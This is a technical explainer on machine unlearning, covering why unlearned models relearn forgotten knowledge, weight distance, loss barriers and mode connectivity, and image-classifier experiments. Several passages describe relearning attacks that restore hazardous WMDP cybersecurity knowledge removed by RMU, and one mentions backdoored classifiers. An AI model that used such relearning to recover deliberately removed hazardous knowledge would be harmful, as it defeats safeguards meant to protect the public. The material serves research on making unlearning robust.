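# Weight-space closeness, shared loss basins and how fast unlearned models relearn

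## Unlearning, relearning and the argument from closeness

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some of its data. Researchers have tried it on image classifiers and large language models, but the effect often doesn't last. A model that no longer answers questions about a subject may answer them again after a short further training run, and in some experiments the data for that run did not contain the answers. One explanation is that unlearning leaves the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, close to their original values, so little training is needed to reverse it. This explanation rests on several separate claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

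### Weights, loss and gradient steps

A neural network computes its output from its input using adjustable numbers called weights. Most language models in unlearning research have between one and eight billion of them. The weights, listed in a fixed order, form a vector θ, which is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Two models of the same design are two points in this weight space, with a distance between them.

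The loss is a number that measures how badly a model with given weights does on given data. For a question q with an answer a of |a| tokens, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, use a loss that amounts to

ℓ(θ) = −(1/|a|) Σᵢ log P_θ(aᵢ | q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁),

the average "surprise" of the model at each correct token. It is zero if the model gives every correct token a probability of one, and it has no upper limit.

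Training looks for weights with a low loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in weight space along which the loss L, averaged over many examples, rises fastest, and a gradient step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

The learning rate η sets the length of each step. Training from scratch starts at random weights and repeats the step many times. Fine-tuning is the same procedure started from an already trained model, generally with less data and a small learning rate. Most unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning, and so is the relearning that undoes their effects.

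### What unlearning is for, and the retrained model

Privacy was the first motive for unlearning. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a similar Californian law let people demand the deletion of their data, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Negative Preference Optimization* that a language model can memorise a social security number and print it. Models also reproduce passages of memorised books, and Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, cite recent copyright suits as a reason to remove such text. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) want to remove knowledge that would help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, so that a user who gets past the model's refusals still can't obtain it from the model.

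The forget set is the training data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. Unlearning starts from the original trained model, with weights θ0, and produces the unlearned model, with weights θu. The standard for judging θu is the retrained model, which the developer would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone.

Zero is the wrong target score on the forgotten material, because a model that was never trained on the forget set will still get some of it right, by inference or by luck. Lee and colleagues call it over-unlearning when an unlearned model does much worse than that. Over-unlearning can reveal what was removed, because an abnormally high loss on a text is evidence that the text was once in the training data.

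Retraining is the ideal, but it is expensive, which is the main reason developers use approximate methods instead. Under the GDPR, a developer has 30 days to honour each deletion request, so two requests a month apart would mean two complete training runs. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built the unlearning benchmark BLUR, note that with language models, researchers also often lack the original training data and cannot trace a behaviour to particular documents. Tracing is hardest for hazardous knowledge, where nobody has a full list of what to leave out.

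### The methods and test sets that recur

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of training and climbs the loss on the forget set. The hope is that this "reverts" the earlier descent. Because the loss has no ceiling and the push does not weaken, the model soon produces gibberish, a failure that Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. Gradient difference adds a counterweight by minimising the retain-set loss minus the forget-set loss. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, minimises

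(2/β) · E[log(1 + (P_θ(y|x) / P_θ0(y|x))^β)]

over forget-set prompts x and answers y. The push fades once an answer has become much less likely than it was under the original model, and as β goes to zero the method turns back into gradient ascent. SCRUB also works on outputs. It drives the model's predicted probabilities away from the original model's on the forget set and holds them close on the retain set.

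Other methods act on activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes between input and output. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), from Li and colleagues, pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a random vector while preserving those on harmless text. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced circuit breakers to guard against harmful outputs. They turn the activations on unwanted material away from their original direction. Fine-tuning with weight decay continues training on only the retain set and shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is expected to gradually weaken whatever the retain set does not need.

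Three test sets come up repeatedly. TOFU consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 authors, then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. Since the authors do not exist, the model has no other source for the facts, and producing a reference model takes little compute because it only requires repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set. MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and scores six properties, including verbatim recall, factual recall and privacy leakage. WMDP has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Unlearning succeeds on WMDP if the model's accuracy falls to about 25%, the level of guessing, without a loss of general ability. TOFU and MUSE remain in use. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) scores methods on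 both, and measures how far each result is from the retrained model's rather than how low it is.

### Relearning and the fair comparison

Relearning is the return of forgotten knowledge when an unlearned model is trained further. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on Harry Potter material, made it unlearn that material, and then fine-tuned it on excerpts that left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" after unlearning and "Hermione Granger" after relearning.

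That absence matters because any capable model can learn a fact from data that states it, so fine-tuning on the forget set will always "restore" the knowledge eventually, whatever unlearning did. The unlearned model's relearning speed therefore has to be compared with that of a retrained model that never had the knowledge. The saving is 1 − T_u/T_r, where T_u is the number of training steps the unlearned model needs to pass a stated performance threshold on the forgotten material, and T_r is the number the retrained model needs on the same data. If the unlearned model passes 70% accuracy after 200 steps and the retrained model after 210, the saving is only about 5%. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) builds the same comparison into its definition of ideal unlearning, under which accuracy on the forget set after relearning should rise no higher than it would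 in a retrained model given the same further training.

*Lost but not erased* (2026) reports a relearning speedup too small to detect from a step count without a control. The speech models in the experiment had learned German and then lost it through learning another language, not through an unlearning method. They relearned German to 70% accuracy in 12.8% fewer steps (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 14.8%) than control models whose earlier language had been English.

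Language-model researchers seldom have a retrained model for comparison, so they instead fine-tune the unlearned model on data that lacks the answers. If the training text does not contain a fact and gives no means of inferring it, a retrained model should never recover the fact, so any recovery by the unlearned model is a sign that the knowledge had survived. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this design. RMU cut the accuracy of an eight-billion-weight Llama model on WMDP cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%. Fine-tuning on four fifths of the forget set then raised accuracy on the remaining fifth to 54.6%, although the experimenters had made the two parts share as little information as they could. Any information the parts still shared would weaken the evidence that the knowledge had survived.

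### The argument in four premises

Siddiqui and colleagues conjectured that unlearned models relearn easily because their weights have not moved far enough from the original model's. They then measured these distances in image classifiers and found that models farther from the original were generally more resistant to relearning.

1. Unlearning moves the weights little. The displacement θu − θ0 is short, as measured by its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), which is the distance between the two models.
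2. The unlearned model stays in the original model's basin, a region of weight space in which the loss stays low along straight lines between models.
3. From there, a few gradient steps suffice for the model to express the knowledge again.
4. Ordinary training tends to take those steps, even on unrelated data, meaning data that does not contain the forgotten content.

Therefore displacement predicts relearning time: the further unlearning has moved the weights, the more steps recovery needs.

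The first premise, that unlearning moves the weights only a little, fits the way people run these methods. They start at θ0, use a low learning rate (10⁻⁵ in the TOFU baselines) and often add a term that ties the model to its old behaviour. RMU changes only three layers. But nothing about unlearning itself keeps the movement small, and Zhang and colleagues show that for a simple linear classifier, gradient ascent sends the weights off to infinity if left running. Whether a movement is small also depends on what it is compared with, such as the size of the weights or the distance from θ0 to a retrained model. A method that moves far by such a measure and leaves a usable model would count against the premise. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a possible example, REPO, which changes the weights considerably more than NPO does, especially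 in the middle and final layers. REPO also resists relearning better, so this possible exception to the premise is also evidence for the conclusion. The evidence is weak, because REPO applies adversarial pressure directly to the model's activations, and that may be what makes it robust, with the distance a by-product.

A claim that θ0 and θu share a basin must specify which loss it refers to. Loss on the forget set must rise somewhere between θ0 and θu if anything was unlearned, so the claim makes sense only for loss on the retain set or on general text. A marked hump in that loss along the straight line between the two models would count against the claim. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) explains, citing earlier work, that a shared basin might matter because models with a stronger linear connection tend to compute their answers by more similar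 mechanisms. If the old mechanism is still in place, relearning may only have to switch it back on. But a hump would not prove that the knowledge is gone, since training need not follow a straight line.

Premise 3 carries most of the load, and it does not follow from the first two. Closeness guarantees that a short route back exists. It does not guarantee that gradient steps on some new batch of data will find it. The damaging case would be an unlearned model near the original, in the same basin, that relearns no faster than a retrained one. Xiao and colleagues give a reason to think that such cases could exist. They split the activations into components, ordered by how much the activations vary along each, and found that gradient ascent alters mainly the dominant ones. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change in those components and far less of the change in the minor ones.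 In their simplified mathematical model, the recovered share of the change in component k after T steps is about

1 − exp(−cσ_k²T),

where σ_k² is the variance along that component and c a constant. Weight distance does not appear in the formula. Two unlearned models equally far from θ0 could then have very different relearning times, depending on which components unlearning had changed. Their own remedy gives this account mixed support. Confining RMU to minor components barely helped by itself (relearned accuracy on the cybersecurity questions went from 54.6% to 53.9%), but on top of a second technique, which removes dominant components from the gradients, it lowered the figure from 50.5% to 43.3%.

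Whether premise 4 holds depends largely on what "unrelated" means. The BLUR benchmark grades its relearning data by how closely it relates to the task. For the Harry Potter task, the closest grade is text about the character Harry Potter, the next is general material on wizards and magic, and the last is twenty paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless dummy text. Recovery after training on the closest grade would show little about ordinary training. Form can matter as well as topic. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of the relearning effect to syntax, and tests this on TOFU with questions that keep the same question-and-answer format but concern entirely different authors. If recovery disappeared once the format changed too, the premise would fail in its general form, and the explanation would have to refer to the training data as well as the position of θu.

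Even if we grant all four premises, they explain why relearning is fast but don't establish the conclusion that it gets slower with distance. Testing that requires models that have moved by different amounts. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* comes close to such a test by relearning from successive checkpoints of the same unlearning run. Relearning recovered the missing keywords more than 70% of the time when unlearning had been shallow, and less often the longer unlearning had continued, as the argument predicts. But the number of unlearning steps is only a proxy for distance. On TOFU, the unlearning method was gradient ascent, which badly damages a model if run for long, so the later checkpoints may have been slow to recover because of that damage. Separating the two explanations requires unlearned models that have similar scores on both the forget set and the retain set but lie at different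 distances from θ0.

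## What distance, basin and barrier mean

Premise 1 is that unlearning moves the weights only a little, and premise 2 is that it leaves them in the original model's basin. Anyone with the original and unlearned weights can check both, but the results depend on how they measure distance, which loss they track, and how large a rise in that loss they count as a barrier.

### Distance

In symbols, the distance between the original and unlearned models is

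d = ‖θu − θ0‖ = √( Σᵢ (θu,ᵢ − θ0,ᵢ)² ).

This number is hard to interpret on its own because it grows with the size of the model. If unlearning changes every weight by 0.0001, a model with one billion weights moves a distance of 3.2 and a model with eight billion moves 8.9. Dividing by the norm of the original weights gives the relative distance,

‖θu − θ0‖ / ‖θ0‖,

which corrects for this. If a typical weight in both models has size 0.02, both have moved by 0.5%.

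Neither measure shows where in the model the weights changed. RMU, which changes three layers, can produce the same distance as a method that changes every layer slightly. Computing the distance layer by layer recovers some of that information.

A distance also needs something to compare it with. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) compared models of one design (ResNet-50) trained to recognise objects in photographs. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights were 193 apart, and two trained from random weights were 815 apart. By comparison, an unlearned model 150 from the original would be close, and one 800 away would be about as far off as an unrelated model.

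### The straight line and the barrier

The straight line from the original model to the unlearned one is

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ0 + tθu, with t running from 0 to 1.

At t = 0.5 every weight is the average of its two values. Each point on the line is a complete model that researchers can run on data, so they can plot a loss L against t. The barrier is the greatest height of that plot above the chord, the straight line joining its two ends:

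B = max over t of [ L(θ(t)) − ( (1 − t)L(θ0) + tL(θu) ) ].

B is never negative, because the bracket is zero at both ends. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), B is always zero, because its plot never rises above the chord.

This is the definition in Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*. An earlier one, from Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, subtracts the plain average of the two endpoint values. Entezari and colleagues changed the baseline because the average gives a positive barrier even to a loss that climbs at a steady rate from one end to the other. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* measures from the worse endpoint instead:

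B_worse = max over t of L(θ(t)) − max{L(θ0), L(θu)}.

The choice matters when the endpoints have different losses. Suppose the loss is 1.0 for the original model and 1.4 for the unlearned one, and changes linearly between each endpoint and the midpoint.

| Loss at the midpoint | Height above the chord | Height above the endpoint average | Height above the worse endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
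| 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The chord never lies above the worse endpoint, so B_worse is never larger than B. B_worse leaves out a hump that rises above the chord but stays below the worse endpoint, as in the second row. When the endpoint losses are equal, all three measures give the same value. "Barrier" on its own means the height above the chord.

In practice, researchers evaluate the loss at a limited number of points along the path between two models, so they could miss a narrow spike. Entezari and colleagues found that for pairs of independently trained image classifiers, the midpoint alone gave the barrier to within 0.0001. Relying on the midpoint is riskier for an original model and an unlearned one, because the two models differ in kind and the loss could peak anywhere between them.

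Barrier heights are also hard to compare across architectures. On a standard set of handwritten digits, Entezari and colleagues measured a barrier of 0.02 between networks with one hidden layer and 0.89 between ResNet-18s, which are much deeper. Both kinds of network misclassified fewer than 2% of the test digits.

### Linear mode connectivity

In this literature, a mode is a low point of the loss that training reaches. Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is about zero. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) credits Frankle and colleagues with first studying this property. Entezari and colleagues, however, think Nagarajan and Kolter probably observed it earlier in 2019, in simple networks trained from the same starting point.

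Frankle and colleagues tested how much the random order of the training data affects where a network ends up. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different order. They then measured the error along the line between the finished copies and called the network stable if the highest error was less than two percentage points above the endpoint average. When the copies shared only their random starting weights (k = 0), there was usually a barrier. There was no barrier if the copies split late enough, which was after 3% of training for the small classifier ResNet-20 and after 20% for the larger ResNet-50.

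This is a good general reason to expect premise 2 to hold, because unlearning starts from θ0, after training is complete. But both copies in the experiment kept training to reduce the same loss. Unlearning methods raise the loss on the forget set or disrupt activations, and the experiment cannot rule out that this moves a model across a loss barrier. It also doesn't support premise 1, since linearly connected copies could still be far apart in L2 distance.

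### A basin belongs to a loss

Researchers widely take linear mode connectivity to mean that two models lie in the same basin, as *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) notes. Neyshabur and colleagues observed that the literature often uses "basin" loosely for any area of low loss, and offered a formal definition. Their basin is a convex set of weights, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For a given loss, it must meet three conditions:

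1. The loss at a random point of the set differs from the set's average loss by at most ε on average.
2. At the edge of the set, a random nudge of length about δ raises the expected loss to at least 2ε above that average.
3. Continuing past the edge along a line through two points of the set, by a similar amount, does the same.

The definition describes a basin with a nearly level floor and walls around it. For two photograph classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, the estimates were ε = 0.0038 and δ = 49, with an average test error of 21.1%, so the floor was level to within about 0.4 percentage points. These estimates come from extending the line through the two models, which is one slice through a space with millions of dimensions. Most claims about basins rest on a single line like this.

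All three conditions refer to a loss, so premise 2 has to specify one. Suppose the loss on the retain set rises from 1.0 at θ0 to 1.1 at θu without a hump, while the loss on the forget set rises from 0.2 to 4.0. The models then share a basin for the retain loss but not for the forget loss.

The barrier formula alone does not capture this difference. If the forget loss climbs steadily from 0.2 to 4.0, it never rises above the chord, so B is zero. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) requires comparable losses at the two ends as well as a barrier near zero. Under that definition, an original model and a successfully unlearned one are never linearly mode connected for the forget loss. Premise 2 can hold only for other losses, so evidence for it does not directly show whether the forgotten knowledge is still in the weights.

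A path between two models can have a barrier in one loss but not in another. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) connected an ordinary image classifier to one trained to resist adversarial images, which have tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. They found no barrier in the loss on normal images, but a clear one in the loss on adversarial images. Different measures can also disagree along a path after unlearning. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, models along one smooth path had similar recall of the forgotten text but very different privacy-leakage scores.

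### Curved paths

A high barrier on the straight line does not mean that every route between two models is blocked. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, looked for low-loss curves between networks trained from different random weights. One of their curves has the form

φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)θ_M + t²θ_B,

where θ_A and θ_B are the trained networks and θ_M is a control point that bends the path. They trained θ_M by picking a random t, computing the loss of the model at φ(t), taking a gradient step on θ_M, and repeating. For one image classifier (VGG-16) with ten classes, test error reached 90% on the straight line, which is the rate for pure guessing. On the trained curve it never exceeded 7.01%, about the same as for the two networks themselves. The curve was 1.55 times as long as the line.

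A low-loss curve of this kind is much weaker evidence that its endpoints are related than a low-loss straight line. A straight line has no adjustable parts, so low loss along it is a property of the two models. The curve has as many adjustable numbers as a whole network, and the experimenters adjusted them to make the loss low. This worked even for networks that shared only their design and training data, so finding such a curve can't distinguish related models from unrelated ones. Neyshabur and colleagues restricted their definition to straight lines for this reason. The curves are also not unique. Two training runs between the same endpoints, which were 50 apart, produced curves whose bends were 29.6 apart.

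If the measure is accuracy, a connecting path may not need training. Garipov and colleagues point out that in some networks, shrinking the weights of every layer towards zero (and the biases by matching amounts) scales all the output scores equally and leaves the predicted class unchanged. A path can therefore shrink the first network's weights to zero and then grow the second network's weights from zero, losing accuracy only at zero itself, although the training loss rises substantially along this path.

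Models on a trained curve can also lack something that both endpoints have. Zhao and colleagues took two image classifiers with the same backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a small pattern appears in the image. They trained a curve between them on 2,500 clean images. A tenth of the way along, the backdoor worked on only 1.1% of images, down from nearly all, while accuracy on clean images was 88%. Similarly, a trained low-loss curve between an original and an unlearned model would be poor evidence that the old knowledge survives along the curve, and even weaker evidence that it survives in the unlearned model.

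### Far apart with nothing forgotten

Distance and barriers have a further weakness, which is visible in a network with only two weights. It multiplies its input by a and the result by b, and its task is to return the input unchanged. For an input of 1, the squared error is

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)².

Every pair with ab = 1 solves the task perfectly. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) therefore compute the same function, yet they lie √(9² + 0.9²) ≈ 9.04 apart. Their midpoint is (5.5, 0.55), where ab = 3.025 and the loss is about 4.10. The points (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) also compute the same function, but they are only 1.12 apart and their midpoint loss is about 0.016. If (1, 1) were an original model and (10, 0.1) an unlearned one, the distance would be large and the barrier high, even though unlearning had not changed the function the model computes.

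Between (1, 1) and (r, 1/r), the loss along the straight line works out as

L(θ(t)) = [ t(1 − t)(r − 1)²/r ]²,

which is greatest at t = 0.5. The formula stays the same if the line starts at any other solution (s, 1/s) and ends at (rs, 1/(rs)), so the barrier depends only on the ratio r. The step from (4, 0.25) to (8, 0.125) therefore has the same barrier as the step from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5), although it is 3.6 times as long. Small barriers do not chain together either. Three doublings lead from (1, 1) to (8, 0.125) with a barrier of 0.016 each, but the direct line has a barrier of 2.34. The curve b = 1/a joins all these points at zero loss, a case of curved connectivity without linear connectivity.

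The weights of real networks can also be rescaled without changing the output. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying the weights going into a ReLU unit by α > 0 multiplies its output by α, and dividing the outgoing weights by α cancels the effect. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this rescaling symmetry to show that curvature can change while the function stays fixed. In the two-weight example, the curvature at a solution (a, b), measured in the direction where it is greatest, is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1).

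Neuron permutation is another such symmetry. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. For example, a network can compute |x| by adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), with incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and 1. Swapping the units makes the incoming weights −1 and 1. The two versions are 2.83 apart in weight space, and at their midpoint both incoming weights are zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

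Transformers, the design behind current language models, have more symmetries still. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, list several that apply to them:

- In the common "gated" feed-forward layer, scaling one branch up and the next set of weights down leaves the output unchanged.
- An attention head compares tokens by multiplying "query" and "key" vectors. Any invertible matrix M applied to the query weights cancels if the key weights absorb the inverse transpose of M, although some ways of encoding word position restrict the choice of M.
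- The heads can change places, and so can the hidden units.

Undoing these symmetries removes much of the barrier between separately trained models. Theus and colleagues found function-preserving changes that left low or zero barriers between independently trained GPT-2 models. Li and Shen aligned both models at once and reported barriers near zero on Wikipedia text for models with 160 million weights, and small barriers for models with billions of weights. This is stronger evidence than a trained curve because the endpoints still compute the same functions and the path between them is straight.

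Alignment also complicates premise 2. If it can bring almost any two competent models into one basin, it may do the same for the original model and one retrained without the forgotten knowledge. Sharing a basin after alignment would then be weak evidence that the knowledge had survived.

### What a shared starting point changes

These problems are smaller for an unlearned model because it is a modified copy of the original. Each of its neurons starts in the same position and at the same scale as its counterpart in θ0, so a short unlearning run is unlikely to reorder the neurons by accident.

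Gradient steps also tend not to move along a rescaling symmetry. In the two-weight example, the gradient is 2(ab − 1)(b, a), which is at right angles to the direction of pure rescaling, (a, −b). Very small gradient steps therefore keep a² − b² constant, so they can't go from (1, 1), where it is 0, to (10, 0.1), where it is 99.99.

Weight decay also limits rescaling. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) shows that a penalty on the squared size of the weights is smallest at one point on each curve of rescaled solutions. In the example that point is (1, 1), where a² + b² is 2, compared with 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Entezari and colleagues leave rescaling out of their analysis for a similar reason, since ordinary training already tends towards balanced weights.

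These protections are incomplete. The right-angle argument applies to plain gradient descent, but language-model fine-tuning generally uses optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step for each weight separately and can let the weights drift along a symmetry. A penalty on the size of the weights does not prevent rotations of the query and key weights, because a rotation leaves their size unchanged. An unlearning method designed to create a barrier could in principle do so by moving the weights along a symmetry, without removing any knowledge.

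Models that start from the same weights can also end up in different basins. Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. But the barriers between classifiers trained from the same random weights were only slightly lower than those between classifiers trained from different random weights. Sharing pretrained weights doesn't always prevent barriers either. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), text classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained model settled into a small set of separate basins. The alignment procedure left the neurons in their original order, so the barriers probably reflected real differences between the models. Models in different basins also generalised differently to new kinds of text.

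Researchers can check how much of a displacement is only a change of coordinates by searching the equivalent versions π(θu) of the unlearned model for the one nearest the original:

d_aligned = min over π of ‖θ0 − π(θu)‖.

For the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), this aligned distance is zero. Finding the exact best reordering of neurons in a large network takes too much computation, so the search is approximate and its result is an upper limit on the aligned distance. If this limit is far below the raw distance, much of the movement had no effect on the model's behaviour. If it is about the same, the search may have missed a better match.

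## The image-classifier experiments that linked distance to recovery

Siddiqui and colleagues released their experiments on distance and relearning in May 2025 and presented them at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. They used small image classifiers because it is hard to say what a language model should still know after unlearning. A language model's test score depends on how the questions are worded, and the model may work out facts that no training text stated. For an image classifier, the forget set is a fixed list of images, and the score is the share of them that the model labels correctly. Training a classifier takes about three hours on a single graphics card, so they could also produce a retrained model.

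### Twelve methods and a control

Most of the experiments use ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Each experiment has four stages:

1. Train the original model on all 50,000 images for 300 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the data.
2. Pick 500 images as the forget set. In one version all 500 are airplanes, a tenth of that class. In the other they come from all ten classes.
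3. Apply an unlearning method for 100 epochs, at a tenth of the original learning rate.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model for 10 epochs on the retain set plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten images, then measure accuracy on forgotten images left out of the fine-tuning.

Ten epochs on the retain set take about 3,900 gradient steps at 128 images each. The retrained model also went through the last stage, as a control.

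Even when the experimenters added no forgotten images, the relearning data was still related to them. It had the same ten classes and the same kind of picture, and in the airplane version it included 4,500 other airplanes. The original model had also trained on all of these images.

The experimenters compared twelve unlearning methods. Three were new, and the other nine differ in which part of the model they act on:

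- SCRUB, NegGrad+ and Random Relabeling act on outputs. NegGrad+ is an alternating form of gradient difference. Random Relabeling trains on the forgotten images with a fresh random label at every step.
- Circuit breakers act on activations.
- Catastrophic Forgetting and L1 Sparse fine-tune on the retain set with a penalty on the size of the weights. Catastrophic Forgetting is the name here for fine-tuning with weight decay, and L1 Sparse penalises absolute values instead of squares.
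- Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), Weight Attenuation and Weight Dropout edit the weights directly and then fine-tune on the retain set. SSD shrinks weights according to how much they matter for the forget set and the retain set, Weight Attenuation halves every weight, and Weight Dropout sets a random 20% of them to zero.

### Why the forgotten images had to be atypical

A model can label most images correctly without having trained on them, because it has trained on others like them. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, a paper that shares two authors with the classifier study, explain the consequence with an existing measure, the memorisation score. For a training image xᵢ with label yᵢ, it is

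mem(i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained with i] − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained without i],

where f is the trained model and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. If models label an image correctly 99% of the time after training on it and 97% of the time otherwise, its score is 0.02. One of their examples of a high score is a picture of a cat with the label "chair". A model can learn that label by training on the picture, but would not guess it otherwise.

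For a forget set of images with scores near zero, the right way to unlearn is to leave the model unchanged. A model retrained without those images would still label them correctly, so high accuracy on them after fine-tuning would not show that the unlearned model had retained anything from them.

Siddiqui and colleagues confirmed this with three kinds of forget set from the airplane class, chosen using published scores of how consistently models label each image. Before any relearning, the retrained model was essentially perfect on typical airplanes and nearly perfect on randomly chosen ones, since most images are typical. Its accuracy fell below 50% only on the most atypical airplanes, which left room to see a difference between a model that still held the images and one that did not.

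The main results are therefore about memorised exceptions. Triantafillou and colleagues call removing particular examples "untraining", and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, including examples outside the forget set. The classifier experiments test the removal of examples, whereas the goal in WMDP is to remove a body of hazardous knowledge. A relationship between distance and recovery could hold for one but not the other.

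### Recovery from retained images alone

After unlearning with SCRUB, circuit breakers or Random Relabeling, accuracy on the forgotten airplanes was near 50%, about the same as for the retrained model. Ten epochs of training on the retain set alone then raised the unlearned models' accuracy to nearly 100% but hardly changed the retrained model's. In a separate run, Siddiqui and colleagues extended relearning to 300 epochs. The retrained model stayed near 50%, while models unlearned with SCRUB, NegGrad+ and circuit breakers recovered.

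The control rules out the possibility that the retain set simply teaches a model to recognise atypical airplanes. The version with all ten classes rules out the possibility that fine-tuning made the models more likely to answer "airplane". In that version, which used atypical images from every class, many methods again ended near 100%, while the retrained model stayed very low. The methods ranked in the same order in both versions.

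Adding 10 or 100 of the forgotten images helped the retrained model slightly in the airplane version, presumably because atypical airplanes have something in common. It did not help in the ten-class version, where atypical images have little in common.

These results also show that the saving, 1 − T_u/T_r, cannot always rank unlearned models. If the threshold is 90% and the retrained model never reaches it, T_r is infinite and the saving is 100% for any unlearned model that does, whether in 50 steps or 3,000. Researchers then need to compare T_u itself or the accuracy after a fixed number of steps. Siddiqui and colleagues used accuracy after ten epochs.

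An ordinary privacy test would mostly have missed the information that survived unlearning. Siddiqui and colleagues ran a simple membership-inference attack, which uses a model's loss on an image to guess whether the image was in its training data. Random guessing scores 50%. The attack scored 52.2% on the retrained model, 51.6% on SCRUB and 55.0% on circuit breakers, so by this measure SCRUB had unlearned completely. Random Relabeling was the exception, at 94.8%. They acknowledge that more elaborate attacks might have detected the surviving information.

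### Which models had moved, and which had barriers

To test whether the vulnerable models had stayed closer to the original, the experimenters measured the distance for each method, leaving out the batch-norm statistics, which are running averages that a ResNet uses to rescale its activations. In the airplane version the order, from nearest to farthest, was:

Random Relabeling, SCRUB, NegGrad+, circuit breakers, SSD, CBFT, L1 Sparse, Weight Dropout, Weight Attenuation, Catastrophic Forgetting, Weight Distortion, Weight Dist Reg.

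CBFT, Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg are the three new methods. The thirteenth model in the comparison is the retrained one.

The ranking by distance broadly matches resistance to relearning. Random Relabeling, SCRUB and circuit breakers moved the weights relatively little, and their models recovered almost completely. Catastrophic Forgetting and L1 Sparse moved them farther and resisted better, and the two methods that moved them farthest were among the most resistant. Fine-tuning on the retain set with no penalty on the weights did not unlearn the images at all, which is also consistent with the ranking.

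Siddiqui and colleagues write in their abstract that distance and linear mode connectivity can predict resistance, but they give no correlation coefficient for either. Their evidence for prediction across methods comes from comparing a chart of distances with a chart of accuracies. A coefficient over twelve methods would be imprecise, and three of the twelve were designed to separate the models. The comparison also uses only one training run per method. They justify this by saying that the vulnerability is stable and the differences are large, which is reasonable for a jump from 50% to 100% but not for ranking methods with similar results.

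The experimenters compared distance with how much accuracy returned. They plotted accuracy against training steps but did not report how many steps it took to reach a threshold. The curves for the most resistant methods were almost flat, so the experimenters thought longer training might not increase recovery. If a model never regains its old accuracy, rather than regaining it slowly, then no finite number of steps brings it to 90%, and the premise that a few ordinary steps restore the knowledge is false for that model.

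To test for barriers, they blended the weights and batch-norm statistics of the original model with those of each other model and measured accuracy along the line. A dip in accuracy in the middle indicates a barrier. They found one between the original and the retrained model, and they report barriers for Catastrophic Forgetting and L1 Sparse too. They found none for SCRUB. The first two premises therefore held for SCRUB, since its weights had moved only a short distance from the original and there was no barrier between them, and recovery was nearly complete.

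The evidence on barriers is weaker than the evidence on distance. The published plots cover only the retrained model, SCRUB, circuit breakers, CBFT and Weight Dist Reg, and the text gives no barrier heights. The plots show accuracy, although a barrier is defined as a rise in loss. Interpolated batch-norm statistics also may not match the activations of the interpolated network, which could deepen the dip in accuracy.

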